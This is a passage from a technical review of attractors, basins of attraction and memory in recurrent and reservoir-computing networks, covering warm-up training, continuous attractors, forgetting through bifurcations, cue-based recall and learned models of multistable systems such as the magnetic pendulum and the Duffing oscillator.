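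This measure counts basins but ignores their sizes. If 100 starting points lead to two attractors, the score is 0.02 whether they split 50 to 50 or 99 to 1. Lambrechts and colleagues stop each run after a fixed number of steps, usually 2,000, and treat two end states as the same if they lie within 0.0001 of each other. A network that drifts slowly or cycles can therefore score as if it had many attractors.

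They tracked the measure while networks learned tasks with long delays. In one task, the network had to report five marked numbers from a long random sequence. The error began to fall only once the network had more than one reachable attractor. Of three training runs of one network type on this task, only the one in which the measure rose and stayed high ended with a low error. Three runs is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show whether the attractors help learning or merely accompany it.

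The warm-up procedure is a more direct test. Before ordinary training on the task begins, gradient descent adjusts the weights for 100 steps to bring the measure close to 0.95. The measure is a count, which has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so Lambrechts and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no comparison of end states with a smooth function of their distance. The test runs get longer during the warm-up, up to 200 steps.

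They applied this to the LSTM, GRU and MGU, three common recurrent designs with gates that control how much of the old state each step overwrites. The simplest task was to read a sequence of random numbers and then output the first one. The numbers have a variance of 1, so a network that always output 0 would have a mean squared error of about 1. After 50 passes through the training data, the conventional networks had an average error above 0.5 and the warmed-up ones had an average error below 0.001, for sequences of 50, 300 and 600 steps.

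Warm-up also helped in a maze task, where the network sees at the start of a corridor which way to turn at its end. In a corridor of length 200, all three designs found the best strategy sooner with warm-up than any did without it. Warm-up did not help networks recognise handwritten digits from a scrambled sequence of pixels, and it made the LSTM and GRU worse. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that this task depends on rich transient activity, which many attractors suppress. Warming up only half of each layer gave results among the best on all four of their supervised tasks. All averages come from three random seeds.

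These gains are hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' argument that attractors weaken the learning signal. One possible explanation is that a warmed-up network already sends different inputs to different attractors. The network would then mainly have to learn to read out the attractors, which requires no signal from the distant past. Lambrechts and colleagues did not test this explanation, and warm-up also changes other properties of the weights, so the number of attractors may not be the only cause of the improvement.

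### Storing a continuous value

A finite set of attractors can store only a finite set of values. If a network stored a number by settling at the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels, a gap of 0.11 between levels would give a mean squared error of 0.11²/12, or about 0.001. Covering the range from −3 to 3 would then take about 55 attractors, and a gap ten times smaller would take about 550.

A continuous attractor avoids this limit because it consists of a whole line, ring or surface of fixed points, each of which stands for a different value. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other. While both are active, their activities x₁ and x₂ follow

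dx₁/dt = −x₁ − x₂ + 1 and dx₂/dt = −x₂ − x₁ + 1.

Every pair of non-negative activities that add up to 1 is a fixed point. The sum s = x₁ + x₂ obeys ds/dt = −2s + 2, so it returns to 1 after a kick. The difference d = x₁ − x₂ obeys dd/dt = 0, so it keeps any value between −1 and 1. A kick to the difference therefore permanently replaces the stored value.

The line of fixed points requires an eigenvalue of exactly zero along it. If each unit also gains a weak connection to itself, of strength a, the equation for the difference becomes dd/dt = ad. When a is −0.01, every stored value decays towards 0, the only fixed point left. When a is 0.01, the difference grows until one unit becomes inactive, and the network has an attractor at each end of the line with a saddle between them. Among small random changes to all four weights, three quarters leave one fixed point and a quarter leave three. Some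 changes preserve a line of fixed points, but the probability that a random change does so is zero.

Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem, and it casts doubt on continuous attractors as models of the brain, where connections fluctuate constantly. It also affects artificial networks, because ordinary training moves the weights in small noisy steps and is very unlikely to land exactly on such a setting. Park and colleagues argue for storing information in lasting oscillations instead, which survive small changes to the weights and keep the learning signal from vanishing. Ságodi and colleagues note that reading a memory out of such oscillations may require a nonlinear output stage.

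### What remains after the weights change

In the two-unit example, the fixed points disappear immediately, but the stored value decays slowly. With a = −0.01, the difference is still 90 percent of its initial size after ten units of time. Ságodi and colleagues generalise this using a theorem by Fenichel.

They write the changed system as dx/dt = f(x) + εp(x), where f has a continuous attractor M, p is a disturbance of the dynamics with a maximum size of 1, and ε sets its strength. The theorem requires that

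- M is connected and compact, so it is a single piece, bounded, and includes its edges;
- the flow towards M is strong everywhere, meaning that every eigenvalue for a direction off M has a negative real part bounded away from zero;
- the equations are sufficiently smooth;
- ε is sufficiently small, with the slopes of the disturbance small as well as its values.

The changed system then has a slow manifold close to M and with the same shape. Nearby activity still flows towards it, and activity on it stays there unless it leaves through an edge, which a ring doesn't have. The two-unit network isn't smooth where a unit falls silent. For such systems, the result also requires that the manifold attracts activity from everywhere, as it does in this example.

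Activity on the slow manifold drifts, and the speed of the drift limits how fast the memory can degrade. If φ is the disturbance along the manifold and x(t, x₀) is the state at time t after a start at x₀, then

(1/vol M) ∫ |x(t, x₀) − x₀| dx₀ ≤ t · max|φ|.

The left side is the average distance between the current state and the original memory. The right side is the longest distance the state could cover in that time.

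In the two-unit network with a = −0.01, the difference changes by at most 0.01 per unit of time. After 10 units of time, the bound on the average error is 0.1, and the actual average for evenly spread values is 0.048. After 1,000 units, the bound is 10, although no two values on the line differ by more than 2. The bound is therefore useful only for short delays. It also omits the error that random perturbations along the manifold add.

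Conversely, if the fastest drift on a slow manifold is η, some change to the dynamics no larger than η would turn the manifold into a true continuous attractor. The speed of the fastest drift therefore measures how far a trained network is from having one.

One example of this collapse comes from models of the sense of direction, which store a heading as a position on a ring of fixed points. Ságodi and colleagues took a six-unit model of the fruit fly's sense of direction and added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights. The ring broke up into 2 to 12 separate fixed points, but they all still lay on a ring, and nearby activity returned to it. Over a range of sizes of weight change, the number of fixed points depended on the direction of the change and not on its size.

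They then trained networks of several types, with 64, 128 or 256 units, either to track a heading from turning-speed signals or to remember the position of a target on a circle. Every solution contained a slow manifold, most often a ring on which stable points alternate with saddles. In networks trained on the turning task over 256 time steps, the error at the end of that period was, on average, below the theoretical bound. Over unlimited time, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, because every memory drifts to the nearest stable point. With eight evenly spaced stable points, for example, a heading can end up to 22.5 degrees off. Networks that performed equally well after 256 steps could differ greatly in accuracy later, so accuracy at the trained length is a poor guide to accuracy over longer delays.

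Two choices in these experiments favour the theory. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the activity during training, which pushes networks towards solutions that strongly attract activity to the manifold. They also excluded from the analysis any network whose normalised squared error exceeded 1 percent.

A ten-unit network that they constructed without such training had a ring but almost no margin, which a picture of the ring and its fixed points would not have shown. The construction prescribes a few fixed points and the behaviour close to them. Kicks of size 0.01 within the plane of the ring died out, but kicks a thousand times smaller in arbitrary directions typically sent the activity away from the ring permanently.

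### Attractors that appear and vanish during learning

Small weight changes also add up during training. In the one-unit network, raising w past 1 turns one attractor into two, and lowering it back below 1 reverses the change. Such a change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation. In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) tracked bifurcations in an 81-unit network as it learned.

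Essex and colleagues trained a continuous-time network with a Hebbian rule, which moves the weight between two units towards the product of their activities. They presented six random patterns of 81 values, each +1 or −1, for 12 time units each, and repeated the sequence until time 6,000. The network's activity and weights change together during learning, so it has no fixed attractors to examine. They therefore froze the weights at many moments, removed the input, and located the fixed points of each frozen network.

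At first the only attractor was the state with zero activity. At time 6.5 it became unstable and two new attractors appeared, as happens in the one-unit network when w passes 1. Two more appeared at 22.9 and four at 35.9. Each of these six instead appeared together with a saddle at a single point, and the two then moved apart. This process also runs in reverse. At time 507.4 two attractors each had a saddle nearby. By 508.9 each pair had almost merged, and by 509.0 all four points were gone.

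When the saddle lies on the edge of the attractor's basin, the margin shrinks to zero as the saddle and attractor approach each other. The attractor's largest eigenvalue also approaches zero, so recovery from small kicks slows down before the memory disappears. Measuring recovery speed could therefore warn of the loss here, unlike in the forest model, where regrowth speed stayed the same until the collapse.

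Having enough attractors did not ensure that each pattern got its own. Essex and colleagues started the frozen networks from the patterns, from points close to them, and from 1,000 random states. At time 500 the fifth pattern led to its own attractor, but by time 2,000 it shared one with three other patterns. At the end of training the network had eight attractors. Two of the six patterns shared one, the other four patterns each had their own, and the remaining three attractors were spurious. In a second set of six patterns, drawn in the same random way, each pattern ended with its own attractor, so the statistics of the training data were not enough to predict which memories would form.

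When Essex and colleagues switched the trained network to a new set of patterns, an attractor that stored one of the old patterns collided with a saddle and vanished about 65 time units later. One round of the new set takes 72 units, so the network had not yet been shown all of it. Machine-learning researchers call such abrupt loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting and usually associate it with a change of task. In this network, the same kind of bifurcation had already removed attractors while the task stayed the same.

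Essex and colleagues propose that forgetting happens whenever the path of the weights crosses a surface in weight space where attractors vanish. They could map the whole surface only for a network with three units and three weights. That network's path crossed the surface outwards at about time 48, creating two attractors, crossed back at 52, destroying them, and crossed outwards again at 79. For the large network, which has 3,240 weights, they computed one slice of one such surface, at a moment when attractors appeared. They used only the fixed points to infer the crossings that destroy attractors.

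Hebbian learning with symmetric weights also differs greatly from the gradient descent that trains most networks in use, and it rules out cycles as attractors. But gradient descent can remove attractors too. Lambrechts and colleagues noticed that, in rare cases, their warmed-up networks lost their multiple attractors during ordinary training.

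## Reservoir networks that store several oscillations

A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with random recurrent connections that stay fixed during training. Training adjusts only the readout, a weighted sum that turns the units' activity into an output, so it takes a single linear regression. The learning signal doesn't have to pass back through earlier time steps, where attractors could weaken it and make training harder.

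*Learning Continuous Chaotic Attractors with a Reservoir Computer* (2021) describes the usual training procedure. A signal drives the reservoir for 50 seconds, long enough for the effect of the random starting state to fade, and the researchers discard the activity from this period. The signal then drives the reservoir for another 100 seconds, and regression finds the readout weights that best reproduce the signal from the reservoir's activity. After training, the output replaces the input, so the network runs on its own as an iterated map with attractors and basins.

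A reservoir with a single unit shows how this creates memories. Suppose the unit follows r ← tanh(0.5r + u), where u is the input and the weight 0.5 never changes. With no input, its only attractor is 0. A constant input of 1.44 makes it settle at 0.96, and −1.44 makes it settle at −0.96, so the readout 1.5r reproduces both inputs. Replacing the input u with the readout 1.5r gives r ← tanh(2r), the network from the previous section that stores one bit.

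Suppose this network rests at −0.96 and someone reopens the loop and feeds in 1.44. The state moves to 0.74, then 0.95, then 0.96. The first step takes it past 0 into the other basin, which the closed-loop network could never do by itself. A short piece of a stored signal used this way is called a cue.

Closing the loop can also weaken the network's attraction to the dynamics it has stored. *Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics* (2026) traces this to directions in which deviations die out quickly before training but slowly afterwards. It proposes designing the input connections so that training affects only a few directions. It uses basin stability to measure how often perturbed reservoirs return to the true attractor.

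### Six memories and a short cue

In *Reservoir-computing based associative memory and itinerancy for complex dynamical attractors*, Kong, Brewer and Lai (2024) trained one reservoir to store six three-component signals. Two were periodic and four were chaotic, including the Lorenz attractor (a standard example of chaos) and the firing of a model neuron. The signals overlap in three-dimensional space, but the reservoir has far more dimensions in which to keep them apart.

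To test recall, Kong and colleagues started the reservoir in a random state, drove it with a cue and then fed its output back as input. A second reservoir, trained as a classifier, identified the memory from a short stretch of output. Its labels differed from a human's on 6 of 1,200 trials. But a short stretch cannot show whether a pattern will last forever, and Kong and colleagues note that some memories may be long transients instead of attractors.

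Without a cue, the reservoir produced the desired memory about one time in six. As the cue grew from roughly 10 to 50 time steps, the success rate rose to nearly 100 percent, with almost the same threshold for all six memories. Cues missing one or two of their three components often worked too. The network's own output replaced the missing components, but recall then required a longer cue. With only one component, some memories never reached a 100 percent success rate. Noise in the cue lowered the highest success rate but did not change the cue length at which success began to rise.

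They also kicked the network while it was running on its own. It always kept its memory after small kicks, but the retention rate fell to one in six as the kicks grew. A network that has switched to another memory keeps producing it and needs a new cue to return to the original.

Storing memories this way requires many more units as the number of memories grows. For half of the trained networks to succeed, 20 memories required about 24,000 units, and 32 required more than 100,000. A second design stored 256 memories with slightly more than 24,000 units by adding a constant input that labels each memory. Each label gives the network a different map, so the memories do not have to share one state space.

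But changing the label leaves the network's state where it was, so the switch fails if that state lies outside the new memory's basin. The network then ends in a pattern it never learned. This happened in 8,110 of 90,000 switches, or about 9 percent. A cue of 24 steps corrected more than 99 percent of these failures. Bursts of random noise also worked if the classifier checked the result after each one, and ten bursts of ten steps corrected 99 percent.

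### Basins that interweave

In *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing*, Kong and Lai (2026) mapped the basins of two such reservoirs, one with six periodic memories and one with ten. They took a plane through a point on a stored trajectory, spanned by two random directions. They started the reservoir from each point on the plane and coloured that point by the memory it led to.

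Around the stored trajectory, the map shows a solid patch of one colour, called the head of the basin. Farther out, thin strands of all the colours interweave, like the arms Zhang and Strogatz found in their ring of oscillators. Maps of planes through random states consist almost entirely of these strands.

Kong and Lai also ran the six-memory reservoir from 1,200 random states. Every run ended at one of the six memories, and each memory attracted a share on the order of 1/6, though the shares were not equal. With 95 percent confidence, a run started this way has less than about a 0.25 percent chance of ending anywhere else. Other reservoirs have what *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer* (2025) calls untrained attractors, which were absent from the training data and did not develop out of a stored attractor. Basin sizes can also be much less equal. *Seeing double with a multifunctional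 reservoir computer* (2023) found that in a reservoir with two memories, most starts close to the stored attractors led to the same one.

Kong and Lai measured how predictable the outcomes are by displacing starting states by a distance ε and recording the share f(ε) that switched to another memory. This share is proportional to ε^α, where α is the uncertainty exponent. On a plane, a smooth basin edge would give α = 1, but they found 0.086 with six memories and 0.018 with ten. At α = 0.018, making ε 100,000 times smaller divides the share by 100,000^0.018, or about 1.2.

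| | Six memories | Ten memories |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty exponent | 0.086 | 0.018 |
| Factor by which 100,000 times finer precision cuts uncertain outcomes | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Gain in precision needed to halve uncertain outcomes | about 3,200 times | about 5 × 10¹⁶ times |

The last gain is beyond ordinary computing, because standard 64-bit arithmetic can't resolve differences much smaller than one part in 10¹⁶.

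These exponents are stronger evidence than the maps, because a map can look fragmented even when its pieces have straight edges. Random planes through the state space of Groisman's ring of oscillators look like this, and the straight edges give an exponent of 1 once ε is much smaller than the pieces.

Kong and Lai call the outer regions "riddled-like" but do not claim that the basins are strictly riddled. The heads are a reason to think they are not, because a riddled basin contains no solid region. If every state in a head leads to the same memory, then any starting state whose run enters the head is surrounded by nearby states that also lead to that memory, because the map is continuous. Specifying the starting state more precisely must therefore help eventually, though perhaps only at scales that no computer resolves.

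Numerical error may also affect the results. Groisman cites research on packed spheres in which standard optimisation routines assigned starting points to the wrong basins, creating false fractal edges. A reservoir that runs in discrete steps avoids the error of approximating a continuous path, but it still has rounding error. On a map with intermingled basins, Schultz and colleagues found that basin stability was reliable only close to an attractor, where most starting points belong to its basin. By that standard, measurements of the basins' heads are more reliable than the exact share of starting points that lead to each memory.

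The maps also cover only two-dimensional planes in a space with as many dimensions as the reservoir has units, and random planes can miss rare directions. Kong and Lai tested whether the fixed random connections cause the pattern by mapping one recurrent network that they had trained by backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients. They used low-rank adaptation, which restricts the weight change to a matrix built from a few patterns. The map again shows a head surrounded by strands, so the random connections are unlikely to be the cause, but a single network is weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

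A counting argument by Zhang and Strogatz explains why a few basins that fill the state space must reach far across it. The state of a reservoir with 1,000 tanh units lies in a 1,000-dimensional cube of width 2. If each basin fitted into a box 99 percent as wide as the cube, it would take at least (1/0.99)^1000, or about 23,000, basins to fill the cube. If six basins fill it, at least one must therefore span almost its full width in some direction. The interweaving of the basins in thin strands is an additional finding, since two basins that split the cube in half would also satisfy the argument.

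### How long the cue has to be

Recall works despite this geometry because the cue changes the map while it lasts. If two copies of the one-unit reservoir start in different states and receive the same input, the gap between them at least halves at every step, whatever the input is, because the weight is 0.5 and tanh never enlarges a difference. The copies soon follow almost the same path, which depends on the input and not on where they started. This is called generalised synchronisation.

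Kong and Lai measured this convergence in large reservoirs. They drove one copy with a cue for 300 steps, started a second copy in a random state, and drove both with the continuation of the cue. The distance between the copies shrank roughly exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d₀e^(−λt),

where d₀ is the initial distance and λ is the synchronisation rate. For N units, they give d₀ ≈ √(2N/3). This is the typical distance between two states whose entries are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, because each unit then contributes an average squared difference of 2/3.

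The network can run alone once the remaining distance is no larger than the radius of the head, r_head. To find this radius, they perturbed states along the stored trajectory in random directions and looked for the size at which the rate of return fell below 90 percent. Setting d(t) equal to r_head gives e^(λt) = d₀/r_head, and taking the natural logarithm gives the cue length needed:

t_recall ≈ (1/λ) log(d₀/r_head).

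With the invented values N = 1,000, λ = 0.3 per step and r_head = 0.5, d₀ is about 25.8, or about 52 times the head's radius. The logarithm of this ratio is about 3.9, so the cue must last about 13 steps. Halving the head's radius adds only 2.3 steps, but doubling λ shortens the cue to under 7 steps.

The formula also explains the earlier finding that all six memories needed cues of nearly the same length. According to Kong and Lai, λ varies little between memories in the same network. The radius of the head differs between memories, but it appears only inside the logarithm.

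They tested the formula on reservoirs with a range of settings and on recurrent networks trained with low-rank adaptation. For each memory, they measured λ and r_head separately, then compared the predicted cue length with the shortest cue that worked from at least 90 percent of random starts. The predictions were off by 0.65 steps on average and accounted for 98 percent of the variation in cue length (R² = 0.98). In the system they examined most closely, a cue lasting less than a twentieth of a memory's period was enough for recall.

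This is a demanding test because no constant in the formula was adjusted to fit the recall times. In the illustration above, an error of 0.65 steps would mean misjudging r_head by only about 20 percent. The R² is less informative about the heads because it pools networks with different settings, so much of the variation could come from differences in λ. Comparing memories within a single network would test the role of r_head more directly.

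The formula also treats the deviation that remains after the cue as a random perturbation of the same size. Driving the network may shrink deviations faster in some directions than in others, so the remaining deviation could be unusually likely or unlikely to take the network out of the basin. The formula's small errors suggest that this matters little in the networks tested.

The formula does not cover noisy cues, which Kong and Lai leave to future work along with incomplete ones. Noise would presumably stop the distance from shrinking below a certain level, and if that level exceeded r_head, a longer cue would not help. This would explain why noise lowered the highest success rate in the 2024 experiments.

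### Whether basin volume measures robustness

Kong and Lai conclude that a basin's total volume is not necessarily a useful measure of a memory's robustness. In their reservoirs, a memory can attract a sixth of all random starts and still have a small head, the part of the basin surrounding the attractor. In a one-dimensional example from *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021), the basin's edges lie at distances ε and 1/ε from the attractor. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the basin about ten times wider but brings the nearer edge ten times closer to the attractor.

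The conclusion applies to how large a disturbance a memory can survive once a cue has reached it. Basin volume still matters when there is no cue. If a reservoir starts in a random state, the chance of producing a given memory is by definition the fraction of starting states that lead to it. Switching between memories without a cue works only if the old memory leaves the state in the new one's basin. In the networks with labels, Kong and colleagues found that the success of a switch depended much more on the destination than on the starting memory, which they attribute to the relative size of the destination's basin.

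Menck and colleagues defined basin stability over a region Q that the investigator chooses. Kong and Lai show that the whole state space is a poor choice of Q for a network that will normally face small disturbances, but their results do not count against basin stability as defined. The radius r_head comes from the same procedure, applied to kicks of increasing size around the stored trajectory until fewer than 90 percent return.

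Their radius still does not guarantee recovery, because the network can fail to recover from up to one in ten kicks of that size. In Groisman's ring, the shortest push out of a basin moves just two neighbouring oscillators in opposite directions, which a random push almost never does. If reservoirs have similarly rare escape directions, r_head would overstate how well they withstand disturbances chosen by an adversary.

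## Learned models of systems with several attractors

The reservoirs in the previous section had to reproduce patterns that their designers chose. More often, researchers train a network on recordings of a physical system so that they can run the model in its place. If the system has several attractors, the model's basins have to match the real ones. Otherwise a model of a generator may follow it accurately through everyday fluctuations but settle in a different state after a large push. Researchers can measure the match as the share of starting states from which the model and the system reach the same attractor.

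Researchers rarely test learned models on systems with several attractors. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, surveyed 59 papers on learning dynamical systems from data and counted only three such test systems.

### A pendulum over three magnets

Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, used an iron bob that swings above three magnets. The magnets sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. The bob's position (x, y) follows

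x″ = −0.25x − 0.2x′ + Σ (xᵢ − x)/Dᵢ³

and the same equation with y in place of x. The first term is gravity, the second is friction, and the sum is the pull of the magnets, where Dᵢ is the bob's distance from magnet i. Because of friction, the bob almost always comes to rest at one of the magnets. Before that it can swing erratically, so two neighbouring release points may lead to different magnets.

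Zhang and Cornelius first tried ordinary reservoirs and made the task easy. Each reservoir had 300 units and trained on a single trajectory of 4,000 points, spaced 0.02 time units apart. It then had to reproduce only that trajectory, after a warm-up in which it received the true data as input, like the cues in the previous section. They even tuned the reservoir's settings to that trajectory.

For the starting state examined most closely, the model's error was as large as the motion until the warm-up reached about 6 time units, or 300 points, and then dropped sharply. By that time the bob had barely enough energy left to cross from one magnet to another, so the warm-up data almost determined where it would settle. With a slightly shorter warm-up, the model oscillated wildly and did not settle at any magnet. Other starting states needed warm-ups about as long as their own transients (the motion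 before the system settles), and doubling the reservoir to 600 units did not help.

Kong and Lai's cues could be much shorter because they only had to bring the reservoir close to a stored pattern. A model of the magnetic pendulum also has to reproduce the erratic swings before the bob settles, and the training data contain few of them. If these swings last about 6 of the 80 time units, more than 90% of the training points show damped swings around a single magnet.

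### Supplying the right terms

Next-generation reservoir computing, a variant from 2021, needs hardly any warm-up. It has no random network. The update rule is

x_{t+1} = x_t + W g_t,

where x_t is the full state and g_t is a list of features that the modeller chooses: a constant, the last few states, and nonlinear functions of them. Regression finds the weights W. If the model uses the last two states, two data points are enough to start a forecast.

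The result depended on the choice of nonlinear functions. With polynomials, the forecasts from most starting points ran off to infinity, and even a version with 6,188 features was right only close to the magnets. Zhang and Cornelius then tried functions with roughly the shape of a magnet's pull but centred at random places. With a thousand of these, the model predicted the correct magnet for 53.4 percent of starting points, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. When they supplied the exact force terms, accuracy rose to 98.6 percent. A model with the exact terms reached 85 percent after training on one trajectory, which visits only one basin, and over 98 percent when the data points were closer together in time.

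The exact terms help so much because they allow the rule to match a standard numerical method for solving the equations. In the simplest such method, the next state is the current state plus the rate of change multiplied by a small time step. Regression only has to find the coefficients, which are the same in every basin.

Small errors in the terms made the predictions much less accurate. When Zhang and Cornelius shifted each magnet's assumed coordinates by random amounts of up to 0.01, about 1 percent of the distance between magnets, accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to below 50 percent. Even shifts of 0.00001 had a noticeable effect. Part of the drop may be due to the pendulum itself, since a simulation with the right equations but slightly misplaced magnets would also send some starts to the wrong magnet.

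Generic features also failed on their second system, although its basins are much simpler. This system is the ring of oscillators that Zhang and Strogatz studied, where each oscillator's phase θᵢ responds to its neighbours through terms like sin(θⱼ − θᵢ). With nine oscillators, models built on polynomials or on sines and cosines of the individual phases did about as well as random guessing. Models built on the exact terms were over 99 percent accurate, and 97.5 percent accurate on a slice through the fragmented basins of an 83-oscillator ring.

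Sines and cosines failed, even though the system is made of sines, because the model can only add its features together. The term sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) equals sin θⱼ cos θᵢ − cos θⱼ sin θᵢ, and no choice of weights produces those products.

Models that fit the training data well could still predict the wrong attractor. On the pendulum, the models with force-shaped functions had training errors between 0.0005 and 0.003. Yet all three kinds of model, including the one with exact terms, sometimes predicted the wrong magnet from a starting point in their own training set. In training, a model predicts each step from true data, but in a forecast it predicts each step from its own previous output, so errors accumulate. Near a repelling point with a slope of 1.5, for example, an error of 0.001 grows past 0.1 in twelve steps, which can be enough to move the forecast into another basin.

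### What data from one basin leave open

Göring and colleagues asked when a model trained on data from some basins must also be accurate in the others. Rounding errors make even a perfect model of a chaotic system soon drift from the true trajectory, so they used two error measures suited to such systems. The first compares how much time the model and the system spend in each part of the state space. The second is the share of starting points from which the model ends at the wrong kind of attractor or in the wrong place. They prove that if a model lacks one of the attractors, both errors grow in proportion to the volume of that attractor's basin.

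A problem is called strictly learnable if every model in the chosen class that has zero error in the training basins also has zero error in the other basins. This can hold for models built from a fixed library of terms. If the library contains the right terms, one trajectory is generally enough, which agrees with the pendulum results, unless that trajectory satisfies an equation made up of the library's terms. For instance, on a circular orbit with x² + y² = 1, a model can include any multiple of x² + y² − 1 without changing its fit, because that expression is zero at every data point.

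They prove that the problem is not strictly learnable for flexible models such as neural networks, which can approximate any smooth rule. The theorem assumes that the unseen basins contain regions that no trajectory connects, as is the case in their test systems. A system with one variable shows why. Let x change at the rate x − x³, which gives attractors at −1 and 1 and a repelling point at 0. Trajectories that start above 0 stay above 0, so data from the upper basin contain no information about negative x. Suppose the rule stays the same for positive x but becomes x − x³/c² for negative x. The two halves join smoothly at 0, and the lower attractor moves to −c. Each positive c gives a different system, but all of these systems produce the same upper-basin data. A training procedure that receives only those data therefore produces the same model for all of them, and that model can be correct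 for at most one.

The theorem allows a trained network to be right by luck, or because its training favours the kind of rule that the real system happens to follow. Göring and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. Their main test was the Duffing system, a damped oscillator with two resting positions:

dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10.

The attractors lie at x ≈ −3.16 and 3.16, both with y = 0. Three kinds of model were trained on four trajectories from one basin: a recurrent network, a reservoir, and a neural ODE, in which a network gives the rate of change and a numerical solver integrates it. Over 50 training runs of each kind, the models reproduced the basin they had trained on and generally failed in the other. More data from the same basin did not change the recurrent network's results, but all three kinds learned both basins when the data covered both. The results were similar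 for a system with two chaotic attractors.

They traced part of the failure to the initial weights of recurrent networks. With the small weights that researchers normally use, every untrained network had only one attractor, a fixed point. Larger weights gave some networks several attractors but made training almost impossible.

Training also removed attractors that a network already had. In networks that reproduced both basins, further training on data from only one raised the error in the other about twentyfold, while the error in the first barely changed. Dropping the second basin's data flattened the loss surface around the solution that covered both basins. The number of flat directions in weight space rose from about 182 to 311, and the number along which the loss curves upwards fell from 172 to 103. The weights could therefore drift along the flat directions, away from that solution.

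Other researchers have started to use these ideas. *OrthoReg* (2026) uses the Duffing system to test models that combine a library of terms with a neural network. It leaves the cubic term out of the library, so another part of the model has to represent it. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting how a system behaves beyond a tipping point after training on similar systems with different parameter settings.

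### Reservoirs that found the missing attractor

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, obtained the opposite result on the same Duffing system with the same parameters. They trained a reservoir only on trajectories that ended at the left-hand attractor, yet it also located the right-hand one and identified it as a fixed point. It predicted the correct attractor for most starting points in both basins, with errors mainly near the boundary. This worked even when the reservoir received only the position x, without the speed y.

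| | Göring and colleagues | Norton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the reservoir | 500 | 75 |
| Training trajectories, all from one basin | 4 | 10 |
| Length of each trajectory | 40 time units | 5 time units |
| Regression | Plain least squares | Penalty on large weights, noise added to the inputs |
| True data points before each forecast | 1 | 10 |
| Second attractor | Generally missed | Found if the training starts ranged widely |

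The range of starting points in the training data mattered most among the factors Norton and colleagues varied. With positions and velocities drawn between −10 and 10, the reservoir did about as well as one trained on both basins. With a range of −6 to 6, it found the second attractor but predicted the wrong outcome for many distant starting points. With a range of −4 to 4, it missed the second attractor and produced a spurious one near x = 1.11. Adding more trajectories from a narrow range helped little.

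The oscillator's energy, y²/2 − x²/2 + x⁴/40, suggests why. Friction can only lower this energy, and the oscillator needs an energy above 0 to cross x = 0. Released at rest from x = −4, it has an energy of −1.6 and stays on the left side. Released at rest from x = 10 or x = −10, it has an energy of 200 and crosses to the other side before it settles. By symmetry, these two trajectories end at opposite attractors, so the one that ends at the left attractor passes through positions on both sides. Data from a single basin can therefore include the forces around the unseen attractor, though at higher speeds. In the one-variable example above, the upper-basin data include nothing from the other side.

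Trajectory length may matter for a similar reason. Close to either attractor, a deviation shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 4 time units, so a trajectory of 40 units spends most of its time very near the attractor, while one of 5 units mostly covers the approach.

On the magnetic pendulum, Norton and colleagues needed a much larger reservoir, with 2,500 units, and 100 training trajectories, all from one magnet's basin. After a warm-up of 100 points, it predicted the correct magnet for 67 percent of starts, compared with 47 percent for choosing the magnet nearest to the bob at the end of the warm-up. With a 25-point warm-up, the reservoir's accuracy fell to 54 percent. The 100-point warm-up lasts 2 time units, a third of what Zhang and Cornelius's closely studied start required, so reservoir computing does not always need a warm-up as long as theirs. By Norton and colleagues' criterion,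 only 9 of 90,000 forecasts ended at a spurious attractor. But at one of the unseen magnets, the model circled in a small loop instead of coming to rest as the real bob does.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which only establishes that some models with a perfect fit are wrong elsewhere. Norton and colleagues accept that data from one region do not determine the rule in another, and that something in the training must favour the right one. They suggest, but have not tested, that the penalty on large weights may do this by favouring simple rules. Both of their systems are also symmetric, so the unseen basins resemble the seen one and may be easier for a model to get right.

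The experiments conflict with the broader expectation that flexible models will generally fail in unseen basins. The two Duffing studies differ in at least five ways, so it is not yet clear which difference changed the outcome. Success depended on how widely the training data ranged, and a user can't tell from a good fit within the known basin whether the data ranged widely enough.

### Predicting the outcome without the motion

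If only the final attractor matters, a network can learn to predict it directly. Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues (2021), in *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks*, trained a classifier on the Lorenz system at settings where it has two fixed-point attractors. The classifier takes a starting state and outputs the probability that it leads to one attractor rather than the other. It does not compute a trajectory, so it cannot accumulate errors from step to step.

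The classifier needs labelled examples from every basin, since it can only choose among the labels it was given. For each setting, Shena and colleagues used 100,000 labelled states, four fifths of them for training. The classifier labelled 97 percent of starting states correctly when the parameter r, which represents the strength of heating in the Lorenz model, was 12 or 16. At r = 20, where parts of the basin boundary are fractal, it labelled about 88 percent correctly. Its output stayed near 0.5 in the fractal regions, and Shena and colleagues report that a more complex network brought no substantial benefit.

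The uncertainty exponent α gives a rough estimate of how many more labels are needed to reduce a classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier copies the label of the nearest labelled starting point. In three dimensions, the distance to that point shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so cutting the errors tenfold takes 10^(3/α) times as many labels. That is a thousand times as many for a smooth boundary (α = 1) and a million times at α = 0.5. A neural network can do better than this classifier where the boundary is smooth, but it has little to interpolate where it is fractal.

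Classifiers are useful when someone needs to predict many times where a system will settle. *Attractor Selection in Nonlinear Energy Harvesting Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a controller to move a vibrating energy harvester into its high-power state. At each training step, the method has to predict where the device would settle if the controller stopped acting. It uses a classifier instead of running a long simulation each time, so most of the computation happens once, before the controller's training begins.

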